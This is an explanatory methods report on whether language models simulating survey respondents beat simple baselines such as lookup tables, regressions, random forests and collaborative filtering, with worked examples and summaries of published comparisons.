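Each extra trait multiplies the number of cells. Seven traits with four values each make 4⁷ = 16,384 cells, so a survey of 3,000 people would leave most of them empty. In cells with few people, the observed shares depend heavily on chance. If the true share in a cell is p and the cell has n people, the observed share typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 80 percent, the typical error is about 2.5 points with 250 people, 9 points with 20 people and 20 points with four.

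One remedy is back-off, which uses a coarser cell whenever the fine one has too few people. Chen and colleagues set the minimum at 20. For an American respondent, they start with people who have the same degree, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20, they use everyone with the same degree and race, and if that cell is also too small, they use the whole sample. For their international data, they start with people who share the respondent's country, education and age group, then match on country alone, then use everyone.

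The order in which traits drop out affects how strong the baseline is. In the American table, people in small cells lose sex and political views at the same step, although political views probably predict answers to a question such as gun permits better than degree or race do. A researcher could test several orders within the fit half and keep the best one.

Back-off also has an abrupt threshold. A cell with 19 people counts for nothing, while a cell with 20 replaces the coarser cell completely. Smoothing avoids this by mixing the two:

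p̂ = (k + s·q) ÷ (n + s)

Here n is the number of people in the cell, k is the number of them who gave the answer, q is the answer's share in the coarser cell, and s sets how much weight the coarser cell gets. This is the same as adding s imaginary people to the cell, a share q of whom gave the answer.

If all four people in a cell agree, 60 percent of the coarser cell agrees, and s is 20, the smoothed share is (4 + 12) ÷ 24, or 67 percent instead of 100. Smoothing barely changes the share in a large cell. For group A in the invented survey, where 200 of 250 people agree, the same formula gives 212 ÷ 270, or 79 percent instead of 80. The researcher can choose s by trying several values on part of the fit half and keeping the one that best predicts the rest of that half.

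Smoothing is especially useful with log-loss. On a ten-point scale, a cell of 20 people will often contain no one who chose, say, option 3. An unsmoothed table gives that option zero probability, and a single held-out person who chooses it makes the average log-loss infinite.

### The limit for any predictor that sees only the profile

Let D be a person's demographic profile and A the person's answer. No predictor that sees only D can do better on average than P(A | D), the true answer shares among people with that profile. For a two-option question, the proof takes one line. Write p for the true share of people with profile D who agree, and m for the probability of "agree" that a model gives for that profile. A share p of these people agree, which costs the model (1 − m)², and the rest disagree, which costs it m². The expected one-option Brier score is

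p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m² = p(1 − p) + (m − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from disagreement among people with the same profile, so the model cannot change it. The other term, (m − p)², is zero only if m equals p. In the invented survey, p(1 − p) is 0.16 for group A and 0.24 for group B, which averages to the lookup table's score of 0.20. The marginal distribution predicts 0.6 for both groups, which is 0.2 away from each true share. This error adds 0.04 to the lookup table's score, for a total of 0.24.

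The same holds for the other measures. Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true shares gives the best average score. A predictor maximizes accuracy by naming each profile's most common answer, which follows from P(A | D).

A table with plenty of people in every cell comes close to P(A | D), so a model that receives the same traits can at best tie with it, however the model arrives at its predictions. Inferring in detail why people with a given profile support euthanasia might help a model estimate P(A | D), but the model still could not distinguish Anna from Ben if both had the same profile. A tie with a good lookup table therefore does not show that a model lacks any representation of reasons, because the comparison cannot reveal one.

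The proof assumes that the person's own answer was not in the model's training data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that public survey files may be in that data, and a detailed enough profile could match a single respondent in a file. Memorised answers would inflate the model's score.

### When a model can beat the table

Real tables fall short of P(A | D), which leaves room for a model to win. The most common reason is sparse cells. The average squared error of a share estimated from n people is p(1 − p)/n. A model that misses the true share by b therefore beats an unsmoothed table, on average, when

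n < p(1 − p) ÷ b².

If the true share is 80 percent, a model that is off by 10 points is more accurate than the table in cells with fewer than 16 people, and a model that is off by 5 points is more accurate in cells with fewer than 64. Smoothing usually lowers these thresholds, because it makes the table more accurate in small cells.

But models may also be less accurate for small groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which simulated samples came within four percentage points of the population figures on frequently asked political questions, but missed subgroup figures by 10 points on average and by up to 30 points in the smallest subgroups. Some of this error must come from the human data, since a survey that reached only 20 people in a subgroup would typically miss that subgroup's true share by about 11 points on an evenly divided question. The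 30-point misses therefore do not show how far the model was from the truth.

A table can also be out of date. If support for a policy has risen by ten points in every cell since the survey, the table is ten points too low, no matter how many people were surveyed. A model's training data also has a cut-off date, but it may include text about the change.

Nobody can build a table for a question that no survey has asked. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and real mean answers on 22 candidate questions and found a rank correlation of 0.71, so the model predicted fairly well which questions would get high answers and which would get low ones. This is useful for designing a survey, but it does not show that the model can predict which people will give which answers.

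### Four models against the table

Chen and colleagues used the lookup table as their main baseline in the broadest of these comparisons. They took ten questions on subjects such as trust, abortion, the death penalty and gun permits from the 2016–2024 waves of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They took another 16, on subjects such as corruption, immigration and the importance of God, from the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

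The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model a respondent's demographic profile in two prompts, one asking for a single answer and the other for a probability for each option, and ran every prompt twice. They also fitted four baselines on half of the human respondents: the most common answer, the lookup table, logistic regression (which gives each trait a weight) and a random forest (which averages many decision trees). They scored the models and baselines on people from the other half.

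The table had less information than the models. The American prompts listed seven traits: age, sex, race, degree, region, political views and party. The table used only four. On the international data, it used three of the five traits in the prompt and left out sex and the type of settlement. The models could have gained from the extra traits, so the limit proved above did not prevent them from beating the table.

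None of them did. The table below shows the share of answers that each predictor got exactly right.

| Predictor | US, single answer | US, distribution | World, single answer | World, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.170 | 0.269* |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.563 | 0.589 | 0.236 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.569 | 0.582 | 0.249 | 0.267 |
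| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.509* | 0.179 | 0.182* |

\* At least 40 percent of replies were unreadable, and the figure covers only the readable ones. On the rows with readable replies, the lookup table scored 0.586 for Llama 3.1 8B on the US data. On the world data, it scored 0.404 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.400 for Llama 3.1 8B.

On the American questions, the three larger models roughly tied with the table when using the better of their two prompts. Sonnet with the distribution prompt came closest, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its margin ran from 2.8 points below the table to 2.2 points above. Logistic regression scored 0.622 using all seven traits, so the extra traits contained useful information, or at least there was a better way to use the traits than the lookup table's. The random forest scored only 0.583 with the same seven traits.

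The gaps on world values are much wider, at 14 to 22 points for single answers, and every model also scored below the logistic regression and the random forest. The lookup table had a large advantage here because it contained real answers to the same questions from people in the same country, while the models had to infer what people in each of the 63 countries would say.

Exact accuracy makes this gap look larger than other measures do. Many of the international questions have ten-point scales, on which a small error in the predicted shares can change which option comes out on top. Measured in scale points, the three larger models missed by an average of 1.83 to 1.86 and the lookup table by 1.74. Log-loss also puts them fairly close:

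| Model | US, model | US, lookup table | World, model | World, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.03 | 0.80 | 2.26 | 1.85 |

The lookup table's score varies because each comparison covers only the rows where the model being compared gave a readable reply. A difference of 0.03 means the model gave people's real answers about 3 percent less probability than the table did, on a geometric average. Sonnet was only slightly worse than the table at estimating probabilities on world values, even though its best guesses were right 11 percentage points less often than the table's.

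The Brier score shows a wider gap for Sonnet on the same data, 0.81 against 0.74. The researchers describe back-off but no smoothing, which may explain the difference. Without smoothing, a table with only 20 people in some cells will give very low probabilities to some points on a ten-point scale, and log-loss penalises this much more heavily than the Brier score does. If this is the reason, a smoothed table would have beaten the models on log-loss by more.

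The sample is also smaller than the paper's totals suggest. With about 100 respondents per question, there were about 1,000 pairs of respondent and question in the American data and 1,600 in the international data. The paper reports totals of 1,986 and 2,916, presumably because it counts both runs of each prompt. A second run adds little information when the model nearly always gives the same answer. However, when the researchers recalculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole respondents, the intervals hardly changed.

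Chen and colleagues' result applies to prompts that contain only demographic traits, and they note that richer profiles, example answers in the prompt or fine-tuning could change the scores. None of the four models dates from late 2026.

### The stereotyping index

A model can match the table's accuracy and still exaggerate how much groups differ. To measure this, Chen and colleagues compare how much of the variation in answers a trait explains in the model's output and among real people:

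η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

stereotyping index = η² in the model − η² among people

η² is zero when the groups have the same average answer, and one when everyone within a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. A positive index means the trait predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's.

Their most striking example is confidence in banks. Among real Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories, and political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in answers. In the models' output, political views explain up to about 67 percent, which gives an index of roughly +0.65. On whether men should work while women look after the home, political views explain about 10 percent of the variation among people and 60 to 69 percent in the models.

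These are extreme cases. The median index was between +0.03 and +0.14 for nearly all combinations of model, prompt and survey. Within the Claude family, the more capable model had the higher index. With the distribution prompt, the median on the American questions was +0.104 for Sonnet and +0.059 for Haiku.

The index can be high even when a model's beliefs about groups are accurate. In the invented survey, with "agree" coded as 1 and "disagree" as 0, the variance between groups is 0.04 and the total variance is 0.24, so η² is 17 percent. This equals the lookup table's skill on the Brier score, because both measure the share of squared error removed by knowing the group. If a model knows the true shares and always gives each group's most common answer, everyone in group A agrees and everyone in group B disagrees, so its η² is 1 and the index is +0.83. This model has the highest possible accuracy,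 but the index makes it look like an extreme stereotyper.

Language models often behave like this when asked for one answer at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that 57 percent of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls. The distribution prompt lets a model state how much people with a profile disagree, so it should be less vulnerable to this problem. Sonnet's index was about as high with that prompt as with single answers, which suggests the way it chose answers was not the main cause of the high index.

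Small samples also inflate η². If 100 people fall into seven groups unrelated to their answers, η² still averages 6/99, or about 0.06. The human η² appears to come from the full survey and the model's from about 100 people per question, so chance could account for part of a median index of 0.05 or 0.10, but it could not account for the result on banks. The American medians also use only three of the ten questions, because η² requires answers on an ordered scale. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with Cramér's V, a measure of association that works for unordered answers. For Sonnet, the exaggeration was statistically significant in 22 of 40 question-trait pairs on the American survey and 23 of 32 on the international one.

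Exaggerated group differences can mislead anyone who uses simulated respondents to choose an audience. When Sonnet gave single answers, its median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the American data and 2.5 times in the international data. It also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50 percent of the American cases and 72 percent of the international ones. On whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, education groups differed by under 5 points among real respondents and by 74 points in Sonnet's answers.

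### Larger samples and newer models

Two studies from November 2026 found the same exaggeration with different methods. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models a profile with age, gender, race, education, party and ideology and compared the models' answers with three American surveys. They then divided the share of variation that party explained in the models' answers by the share it explained in real people's answers.

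| Model | Newspaper op-ed study | General Social Survey 2024 | Federal spending study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 7.6 | not tested | not tested |

Two separate samples of real people differed by a factor of at most 1.2, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the exaggeration. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers drew each answer from the model's own probabilities, so the exaggeration cannot come from always choosing the most likely option either. GPT-6.1-Sol, which they queried in October 2026, is the newest model in any of these comparisons and exaggerated the most. But it answered all the questions for each person in a single call, which may have made its answers more politically consistent.

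Bang and colleagues also tested a simple variant of the lookup table that draws each answer at random from the real shares within the person's party. They measured its error in reproducing the correlations between people's answers to different questions. On the op-ed study, the error was 1.97, compared with 1.10 for a second sample of real people. Profile-based simulations, adjusted to have the same answer shares within each party, had errors of 1.65 with Qwen and 2.64 with Gemma. The random draws made opinions on unrelated issues about half as correlated as they are among people, while Gemma made them about twice as correlated. A table built separately for each question contains no information about which answers go together beyond what party explains, so a model can improve on it here.

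The other study, *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), avoids the problem of small samples. The researchers built one simulated respondent for each of 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and religion. Each profile contained 31 attributes, including 21 statements about personal values. Even 14,000 participants are too few to fill a lookup table with that many attributes, so they instead used a form of regression to predict answers from the profiles. The regression explained 19 percent of the variation in the real participants' answers, compared with 70 percent in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's.

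Part of the difference arises because people with the same profile disagree, while a model's answers for that profile mostly don't. GPT-5-mini's repeated answers to the same prompt showed only 12 percent as much variation as answers from people with the same profile. The models' answers also differed more between profiles than people's did. As a fraction of the total variation in people's answers, the variation explained by profile was 0.62 for Gemini, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.19 for people. A model that gave people's average answer for each profile would also have scored 0.19.

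In their individual-level data, the regression's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's real answers, compared with 0.28 for Gemini's answers and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini's. The models' correlations are close to what would be expected if they had no information about a person beyond the profile. In that case, a model's correlation with people's real answers should be about its correlation with the regression's predictions multiplied by 0.44. This gives 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26, for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24, for GPT-5-mini.

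*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) similarly found that, in surveys about misinformation, regressions explained far more of the variation in simulated answers than in human ones.

On other tasks, models understate group differences. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) examined pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly in human data, including in ratings of how likeable a website looks, and found that models often gave both groups very similar answers. A model can also understate one difference and exaggerate another within the same survey. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the model predicted that city and county residents would differ by only 0.07 standard deviations in how long they kept their windows open, when the real difference was 0.41. For the same question, it predicted that Black respondents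 would keep them open for less time than White respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations, when the real difference was 0.11 in the other direction. A researcher therefore cannot correct a model's group differences by shrinking them all by the same factor.

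## Regression and tree models on demographics

A plain lookup table predicts the answer for each cell using only the answers in that cell. A regression shares information between cells by estimating a weight for each trait from everyone in the sample who has it. It then predicts a person's answer by adding up the weights of their traits.

### From weights to a prediction

The usual form for survey questions is multinomial logistic regression:

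P(answer j | x) = exp(αⱼ + βⱼ·x) ÷ Σₖ exp(αₖ + βₖ·x)

Here x lists the person's traits as ones and zeros, αⱼ is a starting score for answer j, and βⱼ lists how much each trait adds to that score. Taking the exponential of each score makes it positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to one. One answer is the reference, and its score is fixed at zero before the exponential is taken.

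Suppose that fitting this model to an invented three-option question gives these weights:

| | Favour | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Has a degree | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Attends church | −0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |

A graduate who attends church gets scores of 0.1 for "favour", 0.3 for "oppose" and 0 for "neither". The exponentials of these scores are 1.11, 1.35 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 3.46, gives predicted probabilities of 32, 39 and 29 percent. For a graduate who does not attend church, the model predicts 59 percent for "favour" and 18 percent for "oppose".

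Seven traits with four values each produce 16,384 cells, but a regression on a two-option question needs only 22 numbers: a starting score and three weights per trait. It can also predict answers for combinations of traits that nobody in the sample had, but it assumes that a trait shifts the score by the same amount whatever the person's other traits are.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose a degree raises agreement with a statement from 60 to 80 percent among liberals but lowers it from 40 to 20 percent among conservatives. With equal numbers in all four groups, the regression gives the degree a weight of zero and predicts 70 percent for every liberal and 30 percent for every conservative. Adding an interaction, an extra weight for people who are both liberal and graduates, recovers all four rates. But a regression with every possible interaction has as many weights as there are cells,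 which makes it equivalent to the lookup table, with the same sparse cells.

Tree models search for interactions automatically. A decision tree splits the sample on whichever trait best separates the answers, then splits each part again, possibly on different traits. A single tree tends to fit noise in its sample, so a random forest grows many trees, each from a random subset of the people and traits, and combines their predictions.

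### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Multilevel regression with poststratification is an established method in survey research for estimating the answers of small groups that a national survey barely reached, such as the residents of one region. It first estimates the answer shares in every demographic cell and then weights the cells by their census counts.

The first step uses partial pooling, a more general form of lookup-table smoothing in which the model estimates from the data how strongly to smooth. The second step is a weighted average,

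share in the region = Σ N꜀p̂꜀ ÷ Σ N꜀,

where N꜀ is the number of residents in cell c and p̂꜀ is the cell's estimated share.

In the invented survey, 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B agree. The survey reached eight people in one region: six from group A, of whom five agreed, and two from group B, of whom one agreed. The raw estimate for the region is 75 percent. Smoothing with 20 imaginary people per cell gives 81 percent for group A and 41 percent for group B. If the census shows that group A makes up only 30 percent of the region, the final estimate is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.41, or about 53 percent.

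Silicon sampling has the same second step, but its cell estimates come from a language model instead of a regression. When real answers to a question exist, multilevel regression is therefore the natural baseline for estimates about small groups. The published comparisons below use ordinary regressions and tree models, which suit predictions about individuals.

### How much demographics predict

Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, measured how well demographics predict American votes. They used data from 1952 to 2020 from the American National Election Studies, a series of surveys around US elections. For each election, they fitted random forests and logistic regressions to 80 percent of the respondents and tested the models on the other 20 percent. They counted only people who had voted for one of the two main parties.

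The forests predicted 63.9 percent of votes correctly on average from age, gender, race, education and income, and the regressions predicted 64.5 percent. Adding religion, church attendance, region, marital status, home ownership and several other traits raised accuracy to 67.4 percent for the forests and 66.8 percent for the regressions. Accuracy showed no significant trend over the seven decades. For 2020, the best demographic model mispredicted the votes of 34 percent of voters.

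Always guessing the majority answer achieves some of that accuracy without demographics. Kim and Zilinsky point out that 50 percent is not a fair benchmark when one candidate wins easily. About 59 percent of the 2020 voters whom Argyle and colleagues drew from the same survey series chose Biden, so demographics probably improved accuracy by only about seven points over the majority guess that year (own calculation).

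Party identification improves the predictions. The surveys measure it on a seven-point scale from "strong Democrat" to "strong Republican". When Kim and Zilinsky added it to the five demographic traits, their forests generally predicted at least 90 percent of votes correctly from 1996 onwards. Before 1992, accuracy with the same inputs never exceeded 85 percent.

### GPT-3 and the election surveys

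The optimistic case for simulated respondents began with a study of these same elections. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 backstories of participants in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 surveys and compared the probabilities it gave to the two candidates' names as the next word. They counted a Republican vote when the Republican's name had more than half of the two names' combined probability.

The backstories contained up to ten traits: race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. The last two were not available for 2020. GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so it could not have included how anyone voted in 2020.

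The table shows how often its choice matched the participant's reported vote. The first row was calculated for this report from the participants' overall vote shares.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer, all voters | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3, all voters | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3, strong partisans | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3, weak partisans | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
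| GPT-3, independents who lean to a party | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3, pure independents | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

This is a skill score of 0.63 in 2012 and 0.73 in both later years, measured against the majority answer (own calculation), and is far above any score in the comparisons on opinion questions. The correlations were also high, at 0.90 or more for all voters in each year.

But GPT-3 was more accurate for people with stronger partisanship. For pure independents, whose party answer gives no hint of their vote, it was no more accurate than Kim and Zilinsky's demographic models are for the average voter. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists would expect this group to be hard to predict. They also removed traits from the 2016 backstories and found that no single trait accounted for all of GPT-3's accuracy. It could use either party or ideology to predict votes, though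 party was more useful.

### A rule that knows only the party

A simple rule predicts that everyone who identifies with or leans towards a party votes for its candidate, and picks a candidate at random for pure independents. Argyle and colleagues do not report this rule's accuracy. It would almost certainly match GPT-3's on strong partisans, who nearly all vote for their own party, so whether it beat GPT-3 overall would depend mainly on weak partisans and leaners. If those two groups are the same size and the few pure independents are ignored, the rule ties with GPT-3 when about 80 percent of weak partisans and leaners vote with their party in 2012 and 2016, or about 86 percent in 2020 (own calculation).

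The closest published comparison is Kim and Zilinsky's random forest, which uses party identification and five demographic traits. Its accuracy of roughly 90 percent or more is at least slightly above GPT-3's 85 to 89 percent, but the test samples differed, so a gap of one or two points would mean little. A rule using only party would presumably score somewhat below the forest. Even so, a predictor could roughly match GPT-3's agreement figures using little more than the party identification in each backstory.

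This does not refute Argyle and colleagues' claim. They wanted to know whether GPT-3 reproduces the relationships between people's traits and their votes, and one of those relationships is that party predicts votes far better than other traits do. GPT-3 also had no access to the survey's answers, while the forest was trained on thousands of them. The high agreement shows that GPT-3 associated each candidate with the right party, but it is weak evidence that GPT-3 had learned much else about why people voted as they did.

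### Elections outside the United States

In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) gave the models and the baselines the same information to predict how participants in the German Longitudinal Election Study voted in 2017. This information included demographics, religiosity, left-right ideology, party identification, and attitudes to immigration and income inequality. There were eight possible answers, including not voting.

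The researchers scored predictions by macro-F1. The F1 score for each answer combines precision (the share of people predicted to give that answer who gave it) with recall (the share of people who gave that answer whom the model predicted correctly). Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight for every answer, so a predictor cannot score well by ignoring small parties.

Logistic regression, random forests and CatBoost, another tree method, clearly beat GPT-4o and small Llama models used zero-shot. GPT-4o predicted too many votes for parties at the political extremes and rarely predicted that someone had not voted. Llama models fine-tuned on 80 percent of the respondents did about as well as the regression and tree models, but by then they had learned from the same real answers as these baselines.

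Holtdirk and colleagues then removed party identification, by far the strongest predictor, from both the prompts and the baselines. Every method got worse, and the zero-shot models declined the most, so the baselines' advantage did not depend on including party identification.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reconstructed vote shares in the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from the profiles of survey panel members. According to the paper, the average error of the GPT-4o models was within the range of estimates that major polling agencies published before the vote. That is a respectable result for a population estimate, but the polls had to predict the election, whereas the models came out years afterwards and the result may have been in their training data. The study therefore also asked the models about the election without giving them individual profiles.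 A test of individual predictions would still need a fitted baseline like the German one.

### Questions other than votes

Votes are unusually easy to predict from a profile. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in people's answers their recorded traits explain. For the 2012 presidential vote, the traits, which included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, explained 72 percent. In ten datasets where people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, the recorded traits explained at most 10.6 percent, and often under 5 percent.

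Hu and Collier then prompted language models with the same kind of information. The models did better on survey questions where a regression could explain more of the variation, and the best model with 70 billion parameters captured 81 percent of the variation that the regression captured. This is a good zero-shot result, since the model had seen no answers from the survey. But it still did worse than the regression, which Hu and Collier themselves call a weak baseline because it had no interactions.

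On the text ratings, adding the raters' traits to the prompt changed little. GPT-4's predictions explained 56 percent of the variation in one set of toxicity ratings without the traits and 53 percent with them. Most of its predictive power came from the text being rated, which was the same for every rater. These models are several generations old, but newer models face the same limit wherever the recorded traits have little to do with the answers.

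*LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) compared language models with random forests on 30 yes-or-no questions answered by 384 people. Forests fitted to 95 percent of the remaining data were right 74.9 percent of the time, more often than any of the language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 59 percent of the time. With only 1 percent of the data, the forests reached 71.6 percent, about as accurate as the best language models. The language models' one practical advantage was that they could answer a new question without refitting.

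### Gemma 3 and a random forest

*Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025) has the most detailed comparison by type of input. Miranda and Balbi used the 2020 American election survey but left out the vote, arguing that strong predictors such as ideology can hide how well a model simulates people. They chose ten other questions, each with three options, on subjects such as gun rules, refugees and gay marriage.

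The preprint of *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) sorts 25 traits into three types. Nine are demographic, such as race, income and health insurance; seven are attitudinal, including ideology, party, religion and trust in the media; and nine are moral and social views, for example on the death penalty or discrimination. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, answered in the role of each respondent, using every combination of the three types in turn. For each question, a separate forest of 100 decision trees, with up to ten levels of splits, was trained on the same traits for two-thirds of the respondents and then used to predict the answers of the other third.

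The table shows each predictor's best result with any combination of traits. F1 here is an average weighted by how common each answer is. The distance between the predicted and real answer shares ranges from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap).

| Question | F1, majority answer | F1, Gemma | F1, forest | Distance, Gemma | Distance, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun rules | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
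| Admitting refugees | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Racial diversity | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Gay marriage | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Health insurance | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Opioid addiction | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The forest had a significantly higher F1 on six of the ten questions and Gemma on two, and they tied on the other two. Gemma came closer to the real answer shares on six questions and the forest on three. A second model, Qwen2.5 14B, showed the same pattern, though it fell further behind the forest on F1.

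Gemma's good results depended on the attitudinal traits. When both predictors had only demographics, the forest's F1 on gun rules was 0.33 higher than Gemma's. The gap was 0.31 with only moral views and 0.34 with demographics and moral views together. It was 0.08 when each predictor used its best combination of traits, both of which included ideology and party. Gemma apparently needed people's political positions to predict their views on guns, whereas the forest could learn from real answers how the other traits were related to those views.

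The large leads over the majority answer also need careful interpretation, because a constant prediction has an F1 of zero for every answer except the one it names. If a share p of people give that answer, the weighted F1 is 2p² ÷ (1 + p). A score of 0.59 on gay marriage therefore means the majority answer was right for about 71 percent of people (own calculation). Gemma's best F1 on that question was 0.66, which does not establish that Gemma was right more often than the majority answer.

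Miranda and Balbi suggest that Gemma matched the answer shares better because its training text taught it how opinions are distributed across a population. Another possible explanation is that the forest predicted only the most likely answer for each person, which leaves out uncommon answers even when its probabilities are accurate. The published baselines don't include averaging those probabilities or drawing answers from the marginal distribution of the fitting data, either of which would have given shares close to the real ones.

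Gemma also gave one answer per person, at a low temperature, but it produced uncommon answers more often than the forest did. It did not reliably assign those answers to the people who had actually given them. On racial diversity, Gemma's distribution of answers was closer to the real one than the forest's was, but its answers were much more weakly associated with people's own answers (a Cramér's V of 0.26, against 0.43 for the forest).

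### Whether party counts as a demographic trait

When a baseline is compared with a language model, it should include party identification if the prompt states the person's party, even though it is then arguably no longer a demographic baseline. Party and ideology are attitudes, which people can change, unlike age. A study of what demographics explain should therefore leave both out, and Kim and Zilinsky report separate results for this reason.

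For zero-shot models and baselines fitted to large samples, the verdict depends on where party appears:

| Party in the prompt | Party in the baseline | Evidence | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | GPT-3 at 0.85–0.89, demographic models at about 0.66 in 2020 | Language model |
| Yes | Yes | GPT-3 against a forest at about 0.90 or more; zero-shot models in Germany | Baseline |
| No | No | Zero-shot models in Germany; Gemma on gun rules | Baseline |

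The comparison also depends on the sample used to fit the baseline. When Holtdirk and colleagues fitted the regression and tree models only to students, about 6 percent of the German participants, GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Llama models predicted votes better than those baselines, even though all the models had party as an input. None of the studies in the table tested a frontier model from 2026, so a current model might do better in the last two rows.

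Running the test without party as well is useful in practice. Holtdirk and colleagues note that people whose vote is missing from a survey have often not stated a party either, so a method that relies on party may fail when researchers need it most.

Policy positions also add little to predictions of a person's vote once party is known. When Kim and Zilinsky added them to demographics and party, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point on average. Adding everything else in the survey, such as whether a candidate seemed honest, raised it by 7.9 points on average, but this gain has shrunk as voting has become more partisan. Even a model that represented each voter's policy views perfectly could therefore predict votes only slightly better than party does.

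## Collaborative filtering and prediction from a person's other answers

Party identification is itself a survey answer, and it predicts votes far better than age or education does. Other answers can be just as useful. For example, a person's view on abortion is a good predictor of their view on euthanasia, even among people with identical demographic profiles.

Collaborative filtering relies on such links. Film and music services use it for recommendations, and it needs no description of the person at all.

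### Why answers predict each other

In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse used "constraint" to mean that a person's attitudes tend to be related, so knowing some of them helps predict the rest.

In the invented survey, 400 of the 500 people in group A agree with the statement, so a predictor that uses only the group is correct for 80 percent of them. Suppose the survey also included a related statement. Of the 375 people in group A who agree with the related statement, 350 agree with the original one, as do 50 of the other 125. Guessing "agree" for the 375 and "disagree" for the 125 is correct for 425 people, or 85 percent. The limit on predictors that use only a demographic profile no longer applies, because people with the same profile can now get different predictions.

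Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, found constraint across much of the General Social Survey. They trained a model on people's answers and found that adding demographic traits did not significantly change its performance. When they removed up to 50 of the questions most closely correlated with one on same-sex marriage, the model predicted answers to that question only slightly less well, so it had not relied on a few near-duplicates.

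The strength of the correlation between answers and left-right ideology accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation across questions in how well the model predicted the answers. The model did well on private prayer, traditional gender roles and suicide, which have little to do with ideology, and badly on trust in the news media and defunding the police, even though liberals and conservatives differ sharply on both.

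Some people's answers are also easier to predict from their other answers. The model was more accurate for strong partisans than for independents, and for people with graduate degrees than for people who had not finished high school. Kim and Lee found similar gaps with a method that uses no text, which suggests that the gaps reflect how people organize their beliefs rather than whose writing the language model learned from.

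### Nearest neighbours

The most direct form of collaborative filtering is to find people whose answers resemble the target person's. In this invented table, only Carla's view on euthanasia is missing.

| Person | Legal abortion | School prayer | Gun permits | More immigration | Euthanasia | Matches with Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree | ? | – |
| Dev | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree | 3 of 4 |
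| Elena | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Agree | 3 of 4 |
| Grace | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Disagree | 3 of 4 |
| Farid | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | 1 of 4 |

Carla's three nearest neighbours are Dev, Elena and Grace. Two of them support euthanasia, so the method gives Carla a 67 percent chance of supporting it. Another version uses all four people and weights each by the share of their answers that match Carla's. Her predicted chance is then (0.75 + 0.75) ÷ (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25), or 60 percent.

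The researcher has to choose how many neighbours to use. The prediction depends on the quirks of one or two people if she uses very few, and it is the marginal distribution for every person if she uses the whole sample at equal weight. As with smoothing, she can try several numbers on part of the fitting data and keep the one that predicts best.

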